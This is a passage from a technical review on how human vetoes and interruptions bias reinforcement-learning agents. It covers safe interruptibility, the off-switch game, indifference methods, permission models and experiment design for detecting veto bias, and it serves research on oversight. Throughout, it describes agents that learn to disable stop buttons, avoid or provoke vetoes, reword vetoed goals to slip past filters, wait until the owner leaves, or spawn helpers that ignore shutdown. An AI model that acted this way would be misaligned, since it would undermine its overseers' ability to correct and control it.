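Expected Sarsa averages the values of all next actions, weighted by the agent's policy π, where Safe Sarsa uses the value of a single next action. Its target, r + γ Σ π(a′|s′)Q(s′,a′), has the same mean as Safe Sarsa's and less noise. The update ignores vetoes as long as the designer takes the weights from π rather than from recorded behaviour.

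Soft actor-critic, a popular method for robots with continuous movements, gives the agent a bonus for varied behaviour. Its target is r + γ E[Q(s′,a′) − α log π(a′|s′)], where α sets the size of the bonus. The algorithm draws a′ from the current policy rather than the replay buffer, so an imposed action can't enter the target through a′.

Multi-step returns add up several real rewards before adding an estimate, which often speeds up learning. Designers often combine them with Q-learning, but the combination loses Q-learning's protection from veto bias. For example, in a two-step target for entering the study, the first step earns nothing, and the second earns 1 if the owner allows the desk and 0 if she vetoes it. The target again averages 0.5, even though any estimate added at the end uses a maximum.

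Retrace, a standard correction for multi-step returns, multiplies the contribution of later steps by λ min(1, π(a|s)/μ(a|s)) for each choice along the way. π is the policy the agent is learning about, μ is the probability with which it executed the choice, and λ is a constant between 0 and 1. If the agent's own policy would always clear the desk, waiting has a probability of 0 under π. The weight after a veto is then 0, so the later rewards drop out and the target relies on the current estimate of 1. The convergence guarantee requires the true μ, which includes the effect of vetoes, so the selection probabilities in the buffer are useful here too.

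Goal-level Q-learning treats the whole pursuit of a goal as one choice. Its target is R + γ^k max Q(s′,·), where R is the discounted reward from a pursuit that lasted k steps and s′ is the state in which it ended. After an early veto, the robot credits the result to the goal it executed, so the veto doesn't bias the estimate. A late veto, however, changes R, k and s′. If the owner stops half of the desk attempts before they earn a reward and leaves the robot with nothing useful to do, the estimate for the desk falls to 0.5 despite the maximum in the target. Methods like Q(β), which separate the stopping rule from the stops that actually occurred, could correct this.

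Agents can also stop their own pursuits early. *Discovering Temporal Structure* (2025), an overview of hierarchical reinforcement learning, reports that stopping early under one well-studied rule never lowers the agent's value, as long as its skills are fixed. This guarantee doesn't cover an owner's late vetoes, because she doesn't time them by the robot's estimates.

Policy gradient methods adjust the policy directly, making a choice more likely if good results followed it. Langlois and Everitt tested one of them, REINFORCE, on three slot-machine arms that gave rewards of 1, 0 and −1. The modification executed each arm with probability proportional to exp(−3π(a)), which favoured arms the policy was unlikely to choose. Over 100 runs, Q-learning and both versions of Sarsa put all their probability on the best arm and received an average reward of −0.46. The evolution strategy put 65 per cent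 on the worst arm and received 0.55. REINFORCE split its probability almost evenly between the two better arms and received −0.54. It neither ignored the modification nor exploited it, and the researchers left a full explanation to future work.

A more recent variant leaves overridden steps out of the policy update. In *Interruption-Aware Recurrent Reinforcement Learning for UAS Navigation Under Temporary Overrides*, the drones learn with PPO, a policy gradient method that also trains a critic network to predict future reward. During an override, the algorithm sets the learning signal for the drone's proposed action to zero because the drone didn't execute it. The critic still learns from everything that happened, including the overrides.

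This prevents false credit but not avoidance. When the household robot walks into the study, nobody has overridden it yet, so that step stays in the update. The reward that follows averages 0.5, compared with 0.6 in the kitchen, so the policy shifts towards the kitchen. The drone researchers wanted reliable flight after a handover rather than indifference, so their method did not need to prevent avoidance.

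### When the selector is a bandit

If the selector is a one-step bandit, the choice of update target makes no difference, because the target includes no value for the next goal that a mask could change. Q-learning and both versions of Sarsa therefore behaved identically on the three arms. The selector also cannot learn to steer towards unsupervised rooms, because it places no value on where a goal leaves the robot.

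The robot's estimate for the desk is 1 as long as it credits each reward to the goal it executed. This protection covers only the level at which the owner intervenes. Suppose one bandit chooses a room for the afternoon and another chooses goals within that room. The owner vetoes goals, so the goal-level bandit can store executed goals and stay unbiased. The room-level bandit receives only the afternoon's reward, which is 0.5 in the study and 0.6 in the kitchen. Relabelling can't help because its choice of room was carried out, and its target contains no estimate of future reward that a designer could correct. It would need credit for what the robot would have earned without the veto, which the goal-level bandit's estimate of 1 could supply. Bandits that adjust their probabilities directly, as REINFORCE does, lack this protection even at the level of goals.

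### Letting the vetoed goal continue in simulation

Another approach leaves the update unchanged and hides the override from the learner. *Enter the Matrix* (Riedl and Harrison, 2017) proposes a stop button that moves the agent into a virtual copy of its surroundings. Pressing the button replaces the agent's sensor readings with simulated ones and sends its commands to a simulated body. The real machine halts, and the operator can steer it to safety while the learner continues its task in the simulation and keeps collecting reward.

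The agent returns to the real machine in two phases, because the operator may have moved the machine. In the first phase, a copy of the agent with learning switched off drives the real machine back to work, while the original keeps learning in the simulation. The second phase begins when the copy reaches a state with the highest reward the agent has ever received. The system then deletes the copy and reconnects the original to the real machine, so the original never learns from the trip back.

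Riedl and Harrison tested this in a gridworld where a Q-learning agent earned 10 points per step in one cell and lost 1 point per step elsewhere. A simulated person walked around and pressed the button when passing it, and someone then steered the agent off its cell. The agent could disable the button by walking to it. It trained for 10,000 trials of 1,000 steps each. The rewards below are those the agent registered, including simulated ones.

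| Condition | Reward per trial | Disables the button |
|---|---|---|
| No interruptions | 9,967 | No |
| Interruptions only after training | 5,655 | No |
| Interruptions during training | 9,945 | Yes |
| Simulation during interruptions, two-phase return | 9,967 | No |
| Simulation during interruptions, immediate return | 9,758 | No |

With the full method, the agent recorded the maximum possible reward, although its real body spent 263 steps of the trial away from the cell. Returning immediately was less reliable. After the researchers moved the button and removed the penalty for other cells, an agent that returned immediately always learned to disable the button.

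The third row seems to contradict the proof that Q-learning is safely interruptible. The agent probably stored the actions it chose instead of the ones it was steered into, so the interruption became part of the environment it learned from, as with the wet floor.

If the method were applied to a veto, the learner would clear a simulated desk while a frozen copy of the robot loaded the real dishwasher. The selector would record an attempt at the desk and its outcome, and the buffer would receive the transitions that the veto would have prevented. The values would need no special target. The learner would experience no override, so even Sarsa or an evolution strategy should learn what it would have learned without the veto. The method would also provide coverage under a strict veto, which no choice of target can do.

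All of this depends on how closely the simulation matches the real task. Riedl and Harrison warn that if the task is harder in the virtual world, the agent may come to associate the button with worse results, and if it is easier, the agent may try to get itself interrupted. In the two-room example, a simulated desk worth x instead of 1 would make the study worth (1 + x)/2 on average. The robot would avoid the study if x were below 0.2. If x were well above 1, it would gain by proposing goals its owner rejects.

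Pursuing a goal also changes the world in lasting ways. When the learner rejoins the real robot, it has just experienced clearing the desk, but the real desk is still covered in papers. A policy that uses only the current state can handle this because it treats the mess as a new situation. A selector with a memory, or a language model with a written history, would have a record that conflicts with its current observations.

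Riedl and Harrison have no formal proof that their agent can never learn to disable the button. They tested the method only in gridworlds, which are easy to copy exactly. They also assume that the agent can't inspect or alter the code that switches its inputs, and they offer no safety guarantee if it can.

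## What a veto should teach the agent

Suppose the household robot proposes ten goals a day and seven of them are to clear the desk. If vetoes have no effect on its proposals, its owner will have to refuse about 2,500 times every year. This is a serious objection to using the 2016 result as a template for goal vetoes.

Indifference is appropriate for an emergency stop, because a person who halts a robot at the edge of a cliff usually doesn't object to the job it was doing. A goal veto is more informative about what the person wants. The owner vetoes the goal involving the desk because of her papers, and she will veto it tomorrow for the same reason, so a robot that learns nothing from her veto ignores useful evidence.

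Repeated requests also give her more chances to make a mistake. In *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026), participants approved more than half of an AI agent's unsafe requests when they saw a conventional prompt, and still approved about a quarter when the display set out the consequences. Sigaud and colleagues base their case for learning on research on children, who build a model of what a tutor expects and eventually guide themselves as the tutor would. A robot that did the same would not need a reminder to stop proposing the desk.

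However, an agent that learns from vetoes may have a reason to influence them. Armstrong, Leike and colleagues (2020) point out in *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* that if an agent maximises its reward while still learning what the reward is, human feedback becomes something to optimise. A robot that expects more reward from the desk than from the dishwasher would benefit from asking when its owner is distracted.

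The published proposals differ in how much they let a veto change. The household robot applications below are derived from those proposals, and the numbers are again invented.

### Override alone

In Orseau and Armstrong's scheme, an override changes what the agent does but not its values. The robot gains nothing by influencing the owner's answer, and its designers don't need to work out what she meant.

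Arbital's *Utility indifference*, an online explainer, attributes this to "a particular kind of blindness" in the algorithms that keeps the agent from expecting an interruption. GreaterWrong's *Interruptibility*, a wiki entry, adds that the method only changes what an agent learns after an interruption and does nothing about an agent that foresees its first one. A simple bandit selector can't foresee a veto, but a robot that plans with a language model might.

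### Paying for the veto, or acting as if it could not happen

In *'Indifference' methods for managing agent rewards*, Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017) change the agent's rewards instead. Their example is a concert robot that is meant to give wristbands to people who look old enough to drink. It later sells drinks to anyone wearing one and earns 1 for each sale. A human checks only 1 per cent of the wristbands, and the robot loses 1 for each mistake the human finds. The robot gives wristbands to everyone because that earns it 0.99 per person, while giving them only to people who look old enough earns about 0.50.

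The repair is a corrective payment when the robot moves from the first job to the second. If R is the old reward and R′ the new one, the payment is

C = V(R) − V(R′),

where V(R) is the most the robot could still have expected under the old reward, and V(R′) is what it expects under the new one. The payment cancels whatever the extra wristbands would earn at the bar, so the robot goes back to judging people by how old they look.

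A designer could compensate the household robot for vetoes in the same way. In the earlier two-room example, clearing the desk is worth 1, waiting is worth 0, and the owner vetoes the desk half the time. A reward of 1 after each veto makes the study worth 1, as it would be without vetoes. But the designer has to know that the desk is worth 1. If the designer's estimate is 1.2, the robot gets more reward from a veto than from clearing the desk, and if it is below 0.2, the robot avoids the study. Under a strict veto, the robot's own experience can't correct the estimate.

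Arbital describes another flaw, which is that the compensatory reward grows as the new task gets worse, so the agent has no reason to keep that task feasible. If the new task is the dishwasher, worth 0.6, the compensatory reward is 0.4. If the robot has jammed the dishwasher, the compensatory reward rises to 1, and the total is still 1. Armstrong and O'Rourke note that an agent able to delete the compensatory reward would neither gain nor lose by doing so. They suggest cancelling slightly less than the full value of the new task, which gives the agent a small reason to keep the compensatory reward.

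Their other method makes an agent act as though some event Z could never happen. The agent receives a constant reward c if Z occurs and its normal reward otherwise. Because its actions can't change c, it plans only for the case without Z. They prove that this is equivalent to believing Z is impossible, as long as the agent can't affect the probability of Z.

A goal veto breaks that condition, because the robot chooses whether to propose the desk. If c = 0, the robot avoids the desk, as it did in the two-room example. If c = 2, the desk is worth 1.5, and the robot seeks vetoes. The robot values the desk correctly only if c happens to be 1, the same as the compensation.

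An agent that ignores vetoed attempts can cheat in another way. The robot could call its owner over whenever an attempt at the desk was going wrong, so that she would stop it. Every attempt without a veto would then be a success, as if a designer had deleted the failures from a replay buffer.

### A veto as evidence

Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *The Off-Switch Game*, start from an agent that wants to do what a human values but is unsure what that is. The robot can act at once, switch itself off, or announce its plan and let the human decide. Let U be the value of the plan to her, with 0 for switching off, and let π(U) be the probability that she allows it. The robot's incentive to let her decide is

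Δ = E[π(U)U] − max(E[U], 0).

If she allows exactly the plans that are good for her, Δ is never negative, and it is positive whenever the robot thinks the plan could be either good or bad. This requires her decision to depend on U. If she pressed the switch at random, waiting would never be better for the robot than the better of its other two options.

Suppose the robot thinks there is a 70 per cent chance that clearing the desk is worth 1 to its owner and a 30 per cent chance that it is worth −1. Clearing it without asking is worth 0.4 on average. Asking first is worth 0.7 if she always answers correctly, because she stops the robot when clearing the desk would be worth −1.

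Suppose the owner gives the wrong answer a fifth of the time, independently each time. Asking is then worth 0.7 × 0.8 − 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.5, which is still better than 0.4. One veto lowers the chance that the job is good from 70 to 37 per cent, and the robot asks once more. A second veto lowers it to 13 per cent, and the robot drops the goal, so the owner has refused twice instead of 2,500 times.

But if she approves the first request, the chance rises to 90 per cent. Clearing the desk without asking is then worth 0.81 and asking is worth 0.70, so the robot stops asking. With this error rate, it asks her only when its confidence is between 20 and 80 per cent.

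Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that a robot certain of the human's preferences has reason to defer only if the human is perfectly rational. They accept that deference is sometimes wrong. Their example is a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool, which shouldn't offer the child an off switch. Later work relaxed their assumptions. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) covers arbitrary beliefs and patterns of human error. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) finds that when the human is not fully rational, the robot will leave the switch alone only if it is uncertain. It leaves repeated interactions, which matter most for goal vetoes, to future work.

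Critics doubt that the robot will be uncertain in the right way. *Human Control* (Carey and Everitt, 2023) describes an agent that manipulates a person and then corrects her answers for the distortion it thinks it has caused. If it is wrong about the distortion, she ends up worse off than if it had shut down. An agent that left her alone and did as she asked would serve her well whether or not it was right about how manipulation distorts her answers.

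In *The Veto Variable*, a single-author preprint, Clark (2026) considers an agent that regards its goal as settled and sees no value in being corrected. For this agent, a possible veto has only downsides. Even if it wants people to be well off, it still has a reason to avoid vetoes, because it can make them less likely without harming anyone. Clark concedes that the argument gives the direction of this incentive but not its size, and that it reverses for an agent that is genuinely uncertain about its objective.

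### Learning that the agent cannot steer

Armstrong and colleagues ask when an agent can influence what it learns about its own reward. They describe a learning process as a rule that assigns a probability P(R|h) to each possible reward function R, given a complete history h of actions and observations. In their example, a child asks one parent whether to become a banker or a doctor and adopts the answer as a goal. The reward is 10 for banking and 1 for medicine.

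If the child knows that the mother will say "banker" and the father "doctor", the child picks the career by picking the parent. Armstrong and colleagues call this process riggable. A process is unriggable if the average reward function the agent can expect to learn,

Σ P(h|π) P(R|h) R,

is the same for every policy π, where the sum runs over all histories and reward functions.

Now suppose that each parent is equally likely to give either answer, independently of the other. Whichever parent the child asks, the chance of "banker" is one half, so the process is unriggable. It is still influenceable, because when the parents disagree, the choice of parent decides the career. It would be uninfluenceable if the parents always agreed, since asking would then only reveal a fact that was already settled. In general, a process is uninfluenceable if the right reward function depends only on the environment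 μ:

P(R|h) = Σ P(R|μ) P(μ|h),

with the sum over all possible environments.

To repair an influenceable process, a designer fixes a default policy π₀ and asks what the agent would have learned by following it:

P(R|μ) = Σ P(h|π₀,μ) P(R|h),

with the sum over all histories. Armstrong and colleagues compare this with telling an agent to maximise the reward that someone would have written in an envelope if the agent had never been switched on. The agent can still write its own message, but that doesn't change what the envelope would have contained.

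They tested the repair with Q-learning in a small gridworld, where each step reduced the reward by 0.1. The father was closer than the mother, but the default policy was to ask the mother, so her answer counted as correct. The table shows how both agents scored against her answer.

| What the parents would say | What the standard agent does | Its reward | Reward with the repair |
|---|---|---|---|
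| Mother "banker", father "doctor" | Asks the mother although it knows the answer | 9.5 | 9.9 |
| Both "doctor" | Asks nobody and takes the banker's money | −0.1 | 0.9 |
| Each answer equally likely | Asks the father because he is nearer | 2.45 | 5.0 |
| The same answer, either one | Asks the father | 5.2 | 5.2 |

The second row is closest to a goal veto. The agent knows what the answer would be and does better by its own measure if it never asks.

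For the household robot, the default policy could be to announce every goal to the owner in plain words at breakfast. The robot would then learn from what she would have said to that announcement, even if it actually described the desk goal as "tidy the study", asked her teenage son or waited until she was out. In the off-switch game, such tactics also fail to bias what the robot learns if its model of its owner is correct, because her preferences are fixed and her answers only reveal them. A robot that takes every answer at face value can still bias what it learns by choosing how, whom and when to ask.

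The repair limits people's control over a running agent. Armstrong and colleagues warn that if people can modify a learning process while it is running, "it will almost certainly be riggable", and a veto is usually meant to work while the agent is running. Armstrong and O'Rourke note that a default-policy counterfactual doesn't give people control over the agent in the actual world. For example, an owner who finishes her filing at noon can't change what she would have said at breakfast. The designer must also specify in advance what counts as asking and who counts as the owner.

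### What indifference leaves out

An agent that doesn't try to influence a veto may still fail to help its overseer use one. Carey and Everitt define a stricter property for shutdown, with three requirements. The first is that the agent shuts down when told to. The second, vigilance, is that the human asks for a shutdown whenever she would be better off with one. The third, caution, is that shutting down never leaves her worse off than a neutral baseline.

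The household robot could be indifferent to vetoes and still fail all three. It could pass the desk job to a second robot that doesn't receive the owner's veto. It could omit from its description of the goal that clearing the desk will mix up her papers, so she sees no reason to object. Or it could start by spreading every folder on the floor, after which a late veto would do more harm than letting it finish.

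Carey and Everitt say that a variant called causal indifference solves part of this problem. The agent prepares for both receiving and not receiving a shutdown request, but ignores its own influence on which happens. It therefore has a reason not to create helpers that would ignore the request, but still has no reason to keep the human informed. They also propose an algorithm that imposes all three requirements directly, but two of them refer to the human's true preferences, and if a designer could specify those, the agent would need instructions much less.

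### A separate permission model

One way to combine these ideas is to let vetoes train a separate permission model. The selector proposes goals as it would without oversight, and the permission model estimates the probability that the owner would veto each one. If the estimate is at least 0.9, the program rejects the goal and the robot takes the fallback. Otherwise, the owner decides. Only the permission model learns from her answers. The values and progress estimates learn from what the robot actually did, and the program masks goals only when selecting them, never when computing the update target.

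Suppose the permission model estimates the probability of a veto as (vetoes + 1)/(answers + 2). After eight vetoes in a row, the estimate reaches 0.9 and the filter starts rejecting the proposals itself. If the program still sends one in fifty of the rejected proposals to the owner to check whether she has changed her mind, she refuses the desk about 59 times in the first year instead of 2,500. If she then starts approving it, the estimate falls below 0.9 after six approvals, which takes six weeks at about one request a week. The designer should therefore give recent answers more weight.

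The filter must not replace the live veto. Carey and Everitt prove that a system can stop whenever its overseer's current preferences require it and still obstruct her if those preferences change. A permission model that is right only about what the owner wants today has this weakness.

Existing products contain parts of the design, but often use them to learn approvals rather than refusals. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes software that learns which actions a user always approves and then stops asking about them. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026), a survey, finds tools that remember an "always allow" choice and tools that let users attach comments to a decision. The household robot's filter should be able to reject goals but never approve them, because a mistaken approval lets the robot pursue a goal its owner has forbidden,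 while a mistaken refusal only deprives it of some practice.

Recent experiments with language-model agents suggest that the owner should also give her reasons. In *LEANGUARD* (2026) and *MetaPermit* (2026), agents that learned why the system denied a request repeated it less and found a permitted way to continue more often. The permission rules stayed fixed. *From Questions to Decisions* (2026) found that agents improved their plans after a rejection, but only slightly on the hardest tasks. Even an agent that had asked almost no questions recovered, so recovery is poor evidence that an agent tried to find out what the user wanted. In *Auditable Authorization for LLM Agents* (2026), the models carried out none of the denied actions in the main test but left a few approved ones unfinished. These experiments measured what agents did in the rest of a task, with the refusal in the prompt, so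 they don't show how months of refusals would change what an agent learns.

### Where the design leaks

The filter protects the update rules but changes the data. A goal it always rejects gets no more practice than one under a strict veto. The filter also makes mistakes that the owner can't easily see. If the permission model generalises from the desk to the kitchen table, the robot stops clearing a table she never objected to. If the robot proposes clearing the table every two days and one in fifty proposals is sent to her, she would hear about it only once every hundred days. The permission model also learns to predict her answers, including her mistakes, rather than what she would want on reflection.

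A more serious leak occurs if the designer rewards the selector for accepted goals or penalises it for rejected ones. The selector then learns where the permission model is wrong. If there are twenty ways to describe clearing the desk, it needs only one that the model scores too low. If the designer retrains the model on that description, the selector moves on to another. Explaining refusals could speed up this search as well as the search for acceptable goals.

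Leaving out the reward does not fully close the leak, because the robot practices accepted goals and practice can produce learning progress. If "tidy the study" gets past both the filter and the owner, the robot gets better at clearing the desk under that name, and a selector that follows learning progress proposes that goal more often. Judging proposals by the situation they would bring about is a partial remedy, because every description of a cleared desk then gets the same answer.

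The permission model is also riggable if the robot can choose when and how to ask. Armstrong and O'Rourke's concert example suggests a defence. In one version, the robot's reward for serving drinks counts only people whose age a human has checked, and the robot can't influence who gets checked. Similarly, the permission model could learn only from randomly timed reviews in which a fixed program describes the goal. The owner could still veto anything at any time, but vetoes outside the reviews would not train the model. The model would learn more slowly, but the robot would have less to gain from asking when she is likely to approve.

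None of this, including the proofs for Q-learning and Safe Sarsa, covers a planner that can predict vetoes. Such a robot can predict them without the permission model's data, by observing that work at the desk stops when its owner is at home. If it plans ahead to maximise reward, it may wait until she leaves, even if every value update ignored her vetoes. Making it plan as though vetoes were impossible would require events that it can't influence. Its designer would need to give it another reason to ask while she is at home, such as uncertainty about her preferences, as in the off-switch game.

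## Testing whether vetoes have biased an agent

Careful design doesn't guarantee that vetoes leave an agent unbiased, so a designer also needs to test the finished agent. Researchers have run a few such tests for interrupted actions, and the results show how easily the measurements can mislead. The test for goal vetoes proposed later in this section is derived from the earlier arguments, and its numbers are invented.

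### An off switch in a gridworld

*AI Safety Gridworlds* includes a small warehouse in which an agent must reach a goal cell. The direct route runs through a narrow corridor with an interruption cell. When the agent enters that cell, an override has a 50 per cent chance of keeping it there until the episode ends. The agent receives a reward of 50 for reaching the goal and −1 for every step, including steps spent stuck. An episode lasts at most 100 steps. The agent can also take a longer route past a button that disables the override.

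The agent learns from this reward, but the researchers judge it by a performance measure it never sees. The measure counts reward only from episodes without an interruption, so an agent that takes the detour to the button scores slightly worse. The paper calls this measure an imperfect approximation of the 2016 definition, since the measure can fail if the agent knows in advance whether an interruption is coming.

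Two agents were trained for a million steps each. A2C, an on-policy method, learned to press the button. Rainbow, an improved form of deep Q-learning, ignored the interruptions, as Theorem 14 would suggest. Pressing the button changes A2C's plotted score by only 4 points, but the incentive to press it is much larger. If the direct route takes 8 steps and the detour adds 4, an agent that goes straight averages 0.5 × 42 − 0.5 × 100 = −29, while one that presses the button earns 38. Counting button presses would have shown the difference between the agents more clearly than the performance score.

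Rainbow's result depends on two implementation choices. The standard algorithm uses multi-step returns, which make the agent partly on-policy, so the researchers switched them off. In the whisky task, an agent with three-step returns quickly learned to avoid the whisky. The off-switch result is therefore evidence about one-step Q-learning, and standard Rainbow might well learn to press the button. The researchers also had to change the code so that Rainbow learned from the action the override imposed instead of the one the agent had proposed.

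"AI Safety Gridworlds" reports results from 20 random seeds per agent, after discarding the worst quarter of the runs because the A2C learning algorithm was unstable. A test for veto bias should keep every run, because if vetoes made some runs collapse, discarding those runs would hide the effect.

In *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, Çağatan and Zhao (2026) gave four language models text versions of the gridworlds without explaining the rules. On the off-switch task, where the maximum hidden score was about 40, GPT-5-mini scored −18 and Qwen3-235B-Thinking scored 41, but the Qwen model did so by accident. It mistook the interruption cell, marked "I", for an item to collect, walked into it, and concluded after the shutdown that it had picked the item up. They also trained smaller models with reinforcement learning, but not on this task, so their results don't show how interruptions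 affect what a language model learns.

### A bias that came from the counting

*(Non-)Interruptibility of Sarsa(λ) and Q-Learning* (Möhn, early 2017) reported that interruptions strongly biased both algorithms in cart-pole, a task in which an agent moves a cart left and right to keep a pole upright. An interruption ended the episode whenever the cart went more than 1 unit to the right of centre. Sarsa(λ), a version of Sarsa that spreads each correction over recent steps, spent 4 to 6 times as many steps left of centre with interruptions as without. Q-learning spent 2 to 3 times as many.

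Stuart Armstrong pointed out a flaw in the counting. The analysis included every step within 1 unit of the centre on either side. An uninterrupted cart could cross the line and come back, and the steps after its return also counted. An interrupted cart had no such steps because its episode ended at the line. Möhn, posting as rmoehn on the forum LessWrong, explained that even a perfectly indifferent learner would therefore seem to favour the left.

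Suppose both carts spend 50 steps on the left and 50 on the right before they cross the line, and the uninterrupted cart then returns and spends another 50 steps on the right. The interrupted cart has spent half its counted steps on the left and the uninterrupted cart has spent a third, although they behaved identically up to the line.

Patrick LaVictoire suggested ignoring everything after the first crossing. With this correction and ten times as much data, Möhn could no longer draw a firm conclusion. The cart's average position under Sarsa(λ) was −0.12 with interruptions and −0.06 without, and under Q-learning −0.16 with and −0.07 without. Positions within each condition had a standard deviation of 0.37 to 0.49.

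The original numbers had also varied a lot between repetitions. In two of the five sets of results Möhn listed, the interrupted Sarsa(λ) learner leaned further to the right than the uninterrupted one.

Even a clear shift to the left would not have contradicted the proof for Q-learning, because the interruption ended the episode instead of imposing another policy. That made it an event in the environment that a good learner had reason to avoid. Möhn suggested repeating the experiment with the 2016 scheme and adding a way for the learner to disable interruptions.

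### What exists for vetoed goals

As of October 2026, there seems to be no published experiment that vetoes an agent's goals during training and measures what the agent learns as a result. The closest work is on self-play systems, in which a proposer writes tasks and a solver attempts them. These systems often filter out unsuitable tasks before the solver starts, much as an early veto would.

The filter in *Explorer-Zero* (2026) checks, for instance, that any object in a task description also appeared while the proposer was exploring. The share of tasks accepted rose from about 45 to about 80 per cent during training. Proposals can therefore drift towards what a filter accepts, but the acceptance rate alone doesn't show that the rejections caused the drift. The rate would rise in the same way if the proposer had simply got better at describing tasks.

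*Search Self-play* (2025) reports that when the proposer received a negative reward for badly formatted questions, its output became more random and the rate of valid questions collapsed. This is a further reason not to penalise a selector for vetoes, though both filters check whether a task is usable, not whether anyone objects to it.

*Interruption-Aware Recurrent Reinforcement Learning for UAS Navigation Under Temporary Overrides* is the best precedent for the method of a veto test. It studies drones that lose control to a supervisor and then regain it. For each condition in the main experiment, the researchers simulated 500 matched pairs of flights with the same starting positions and environment seed, and with an override in only one flight of each pair.

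They also ran a third flight to find out whether the harm came from the drone's altered memory or its altered position. They put the memory from the interrupted flight into a drone that had followed the uninterrupted path. Collisions rose by 4.6 per cent, so the altered memory did some harm by itself. The drones had finished training before these flights, so the experiment didn't test for bias in learning.

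### A test with matched runs

A veto test could use a similar design, with whole training runs in place of flights. Suitable settings would include MAGELLAN's text world and the block-stacking world of Akakzia and colleagues, where a simulated partner already influences which goals the agent pursues.

Suppose the agent has 40 goals and the overseer strictly vetoes 4 of them before pursuit begins. A second run is identical except that it has no vetoes. The difference between the two runs is the total bias, including the effect of lost practice.

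A third run measures the effect of lost practice separately. The experimenter randomly draws 4 goals of similar difficulty to the vetoed ones, with a new draw for each seed. Whenever the selector proposes one of them, the program silently substitutes the fallback and records only the goal the agent executed. The agent gets no practice at 4 goals in both this run and the vetoed run, but it receives and records vetoes only in the vetoed run. If the withheld goals differ from the twin's as much as the vetoed goals do, lost practice explains the bias. Any additional difference in the vetoed goals is a response to oversight.

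The last part of the test lets the selector give up some reward to prevent vetoes, as the gridworld's button does. This option could be an extra goal that earns nothing, takes one turn and blocks vetoes for the next 20 turns. The experimenter should also offer this goal in a run without vetoes, where it has no effect, to find out how often the selector picks it by chance. A selector that ignores vetoes should pick it equally often in both runs.

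A one-step bandit, which doesn't look beyond the current goal, would probably pass this part however badly vetoes had distorted its other estimates. The experimenter should therefore include an agent that ought to fail, such as one with a goal-level Sarsa selector. A second agent, which records vetoes as failures, would show whether the test can detect bias in the measures of progress. If the test can't detect the bias in these agents, a pass is little evidence that another agent is unbiased.

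Giving both runs the same seed is not enough to match them. *Empirical Design in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) warns that if all components share one random number generator, an extra draw in one run changes every later draw. A veto can cause an extra draw when the program picks a fallback goal, so the environment, the selector, the agent's exploration and the overseer should each have their own generator.

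Matching seeds makes a comparison more precise when the paired results are positively correlated, and otherwise works about as well as independent runs, according to *When Does Pairing Seeds Reduce Variance?* (2025). With language models, the same seed may not reproduce the same run. *ERRAND* (2026), which tests agents' memory, found that the servers running its models remained unpredictable, so it draws conclusions only from comparisons across seeds.

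The timing of the vetoes may also matter. In the drone study, 48 per cent of pairs with one override of 20 steps had an overridden flight that failed and an uninterrupted twin that succeeded, compared with about 30 per cent of pairs with four overrides of 5 steps. A veto test should therefore compare vetoes that come in one long block with the same number spread over training.

### What to measure

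The first measure is the proposal rate, the share of turns in which the selector's first proposal is one of the vetoed goals. The experimenter subtracts the twin's rate for the same goals from the vetoed agent's rate. Counting only first proposals avoids a problem like the one in the cart-pole study. If the selector draws again after each veto, the vetoed agent makes more proposals per turn than its twin, so counting them all would make it seem that the vetoed agent seeks vetoes.

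The second measure is the average signed difference in Q(s,a,g) between the two runs, over states that both have visited. Absolute differences would be positive by chance even between two unvetoed runs, so they would suggest a bias where there is none. This comparison leaves out states the vetoed agent never reached, so the experimenter should also report how many states each run visited.

The third is the difference in estimated competence and learning progress. To interpret it, the experimenter needs to test frozen copies of both agents on the vetoed goals, outside training. If the vetoed agent really is less competent, its lower estimate is accurate. If the copies perform equally well but the estimates differ, the records are wrong.

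The fourth is recovery. After the vetoes stop, the experimenter counts how many attempts the agent needs to reach the competence its twin had when the vetoes stopped, and how many turns pass before it has made those attempts. The run with withheld goals shows how long recovery takes when the agent has only lost practice.

One measurement at the end of training could miss the bias or get its direction wrong. When the household robot recorded vetoes as failures, it almost stopped proposing the desk after four vetoes and proposed it more than ever after ten. The experimenter should measure at several times chosen in advance and report each result separately, because averaging the results could cancel the two effects.

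| Result | Likely leak |
|---|---|
| Vetoed and withheld goals differ from the twin's by the same amount | Lost practice |
| Progress estimates differ, but frozen copies perform equally well | Vetoes in the competence records |
| Progress estimates match, but proposal rates differ | Counts, novelty scores, the goal generator or a language model's context |
| States that lead to vetoed goals have lower values, but only in the run with vetoes | The update target |
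| Values are wrong only close to the blocked goals, in both the veto run and the withheld run | Missing data in the replay buffer |
| The selector prevents vetoes more often than chance explains | A selector or planner that values avoiding vetoes |
| The selector proposes reworded versions of vetoed goals | A reward for accepted proposals, or progress made under the new wording |

The components affect one another, so these patterns only suggest where a leak might be. The experimenter can confirm a leak by changing one component and repeating the runs. For example, if the difference disappears once the agent stops recording vetoes as failures, the competence records were the source.

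### How many seeds

*How Many Random Seeds?* (Colas, Sigaud and Oudeyer, 2018) compared two algorithms using five seeds each and found a statistically significant difference (p = 0.031), although the algorithms actually performed equally well. A veto test with five seeds could produce the same kind of false positive.

The sample size is the number of training runs, not the number of proposals or test episodes within them. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026), a study of random rewards in language-model training, likewise notes that its 200 evaluation questions are not 200 independent training seeds.

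With a 5 per cent risk of a false alarm and an 80 per cent chance of detecting a real effect, a paired comparison needs about

n = 7.85 × (s/δ)² + 2

seeds, where δ is the smallest difference worth detecting and s is the standard deviation of the paired differences. This is a standard approximation. Suppose that the proposal rate varies between runs with a standard deviation of 10 percentage points. The table shows how many seeds the test would need.

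| Difference in proposal rate | Uncorrelated runs | Runs with a correlation of 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 points | 18 | 10 |
| 5 points | 65 | 34 |
| 2 points | 395 | 199 |

With 34 seeds each, the three main runs require 102 training runs, and the two with the prevention goal bring the total to 170. Testing several measures also increases the risk that one of them is significant by chance. Dividing the 5 per cent risk among five measures (the four above and the use of the prevention goal) raises the number of seeds needed from 34 to about 50.

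The formula assumes that the differences roughly follow a bell curve. They may not if, for example, the selector keeps choosing a vetoed goal in a few runs and behaves normally in the rest. *Probe with Participation Trophies* uses a test that randomly flips the signs of the paired differences and checks how often the total is at least as large as the observed one. This test doesn't require a bell curve, but it assumes that swapping the labels within a pair would make no difference if vetoes had no effect.

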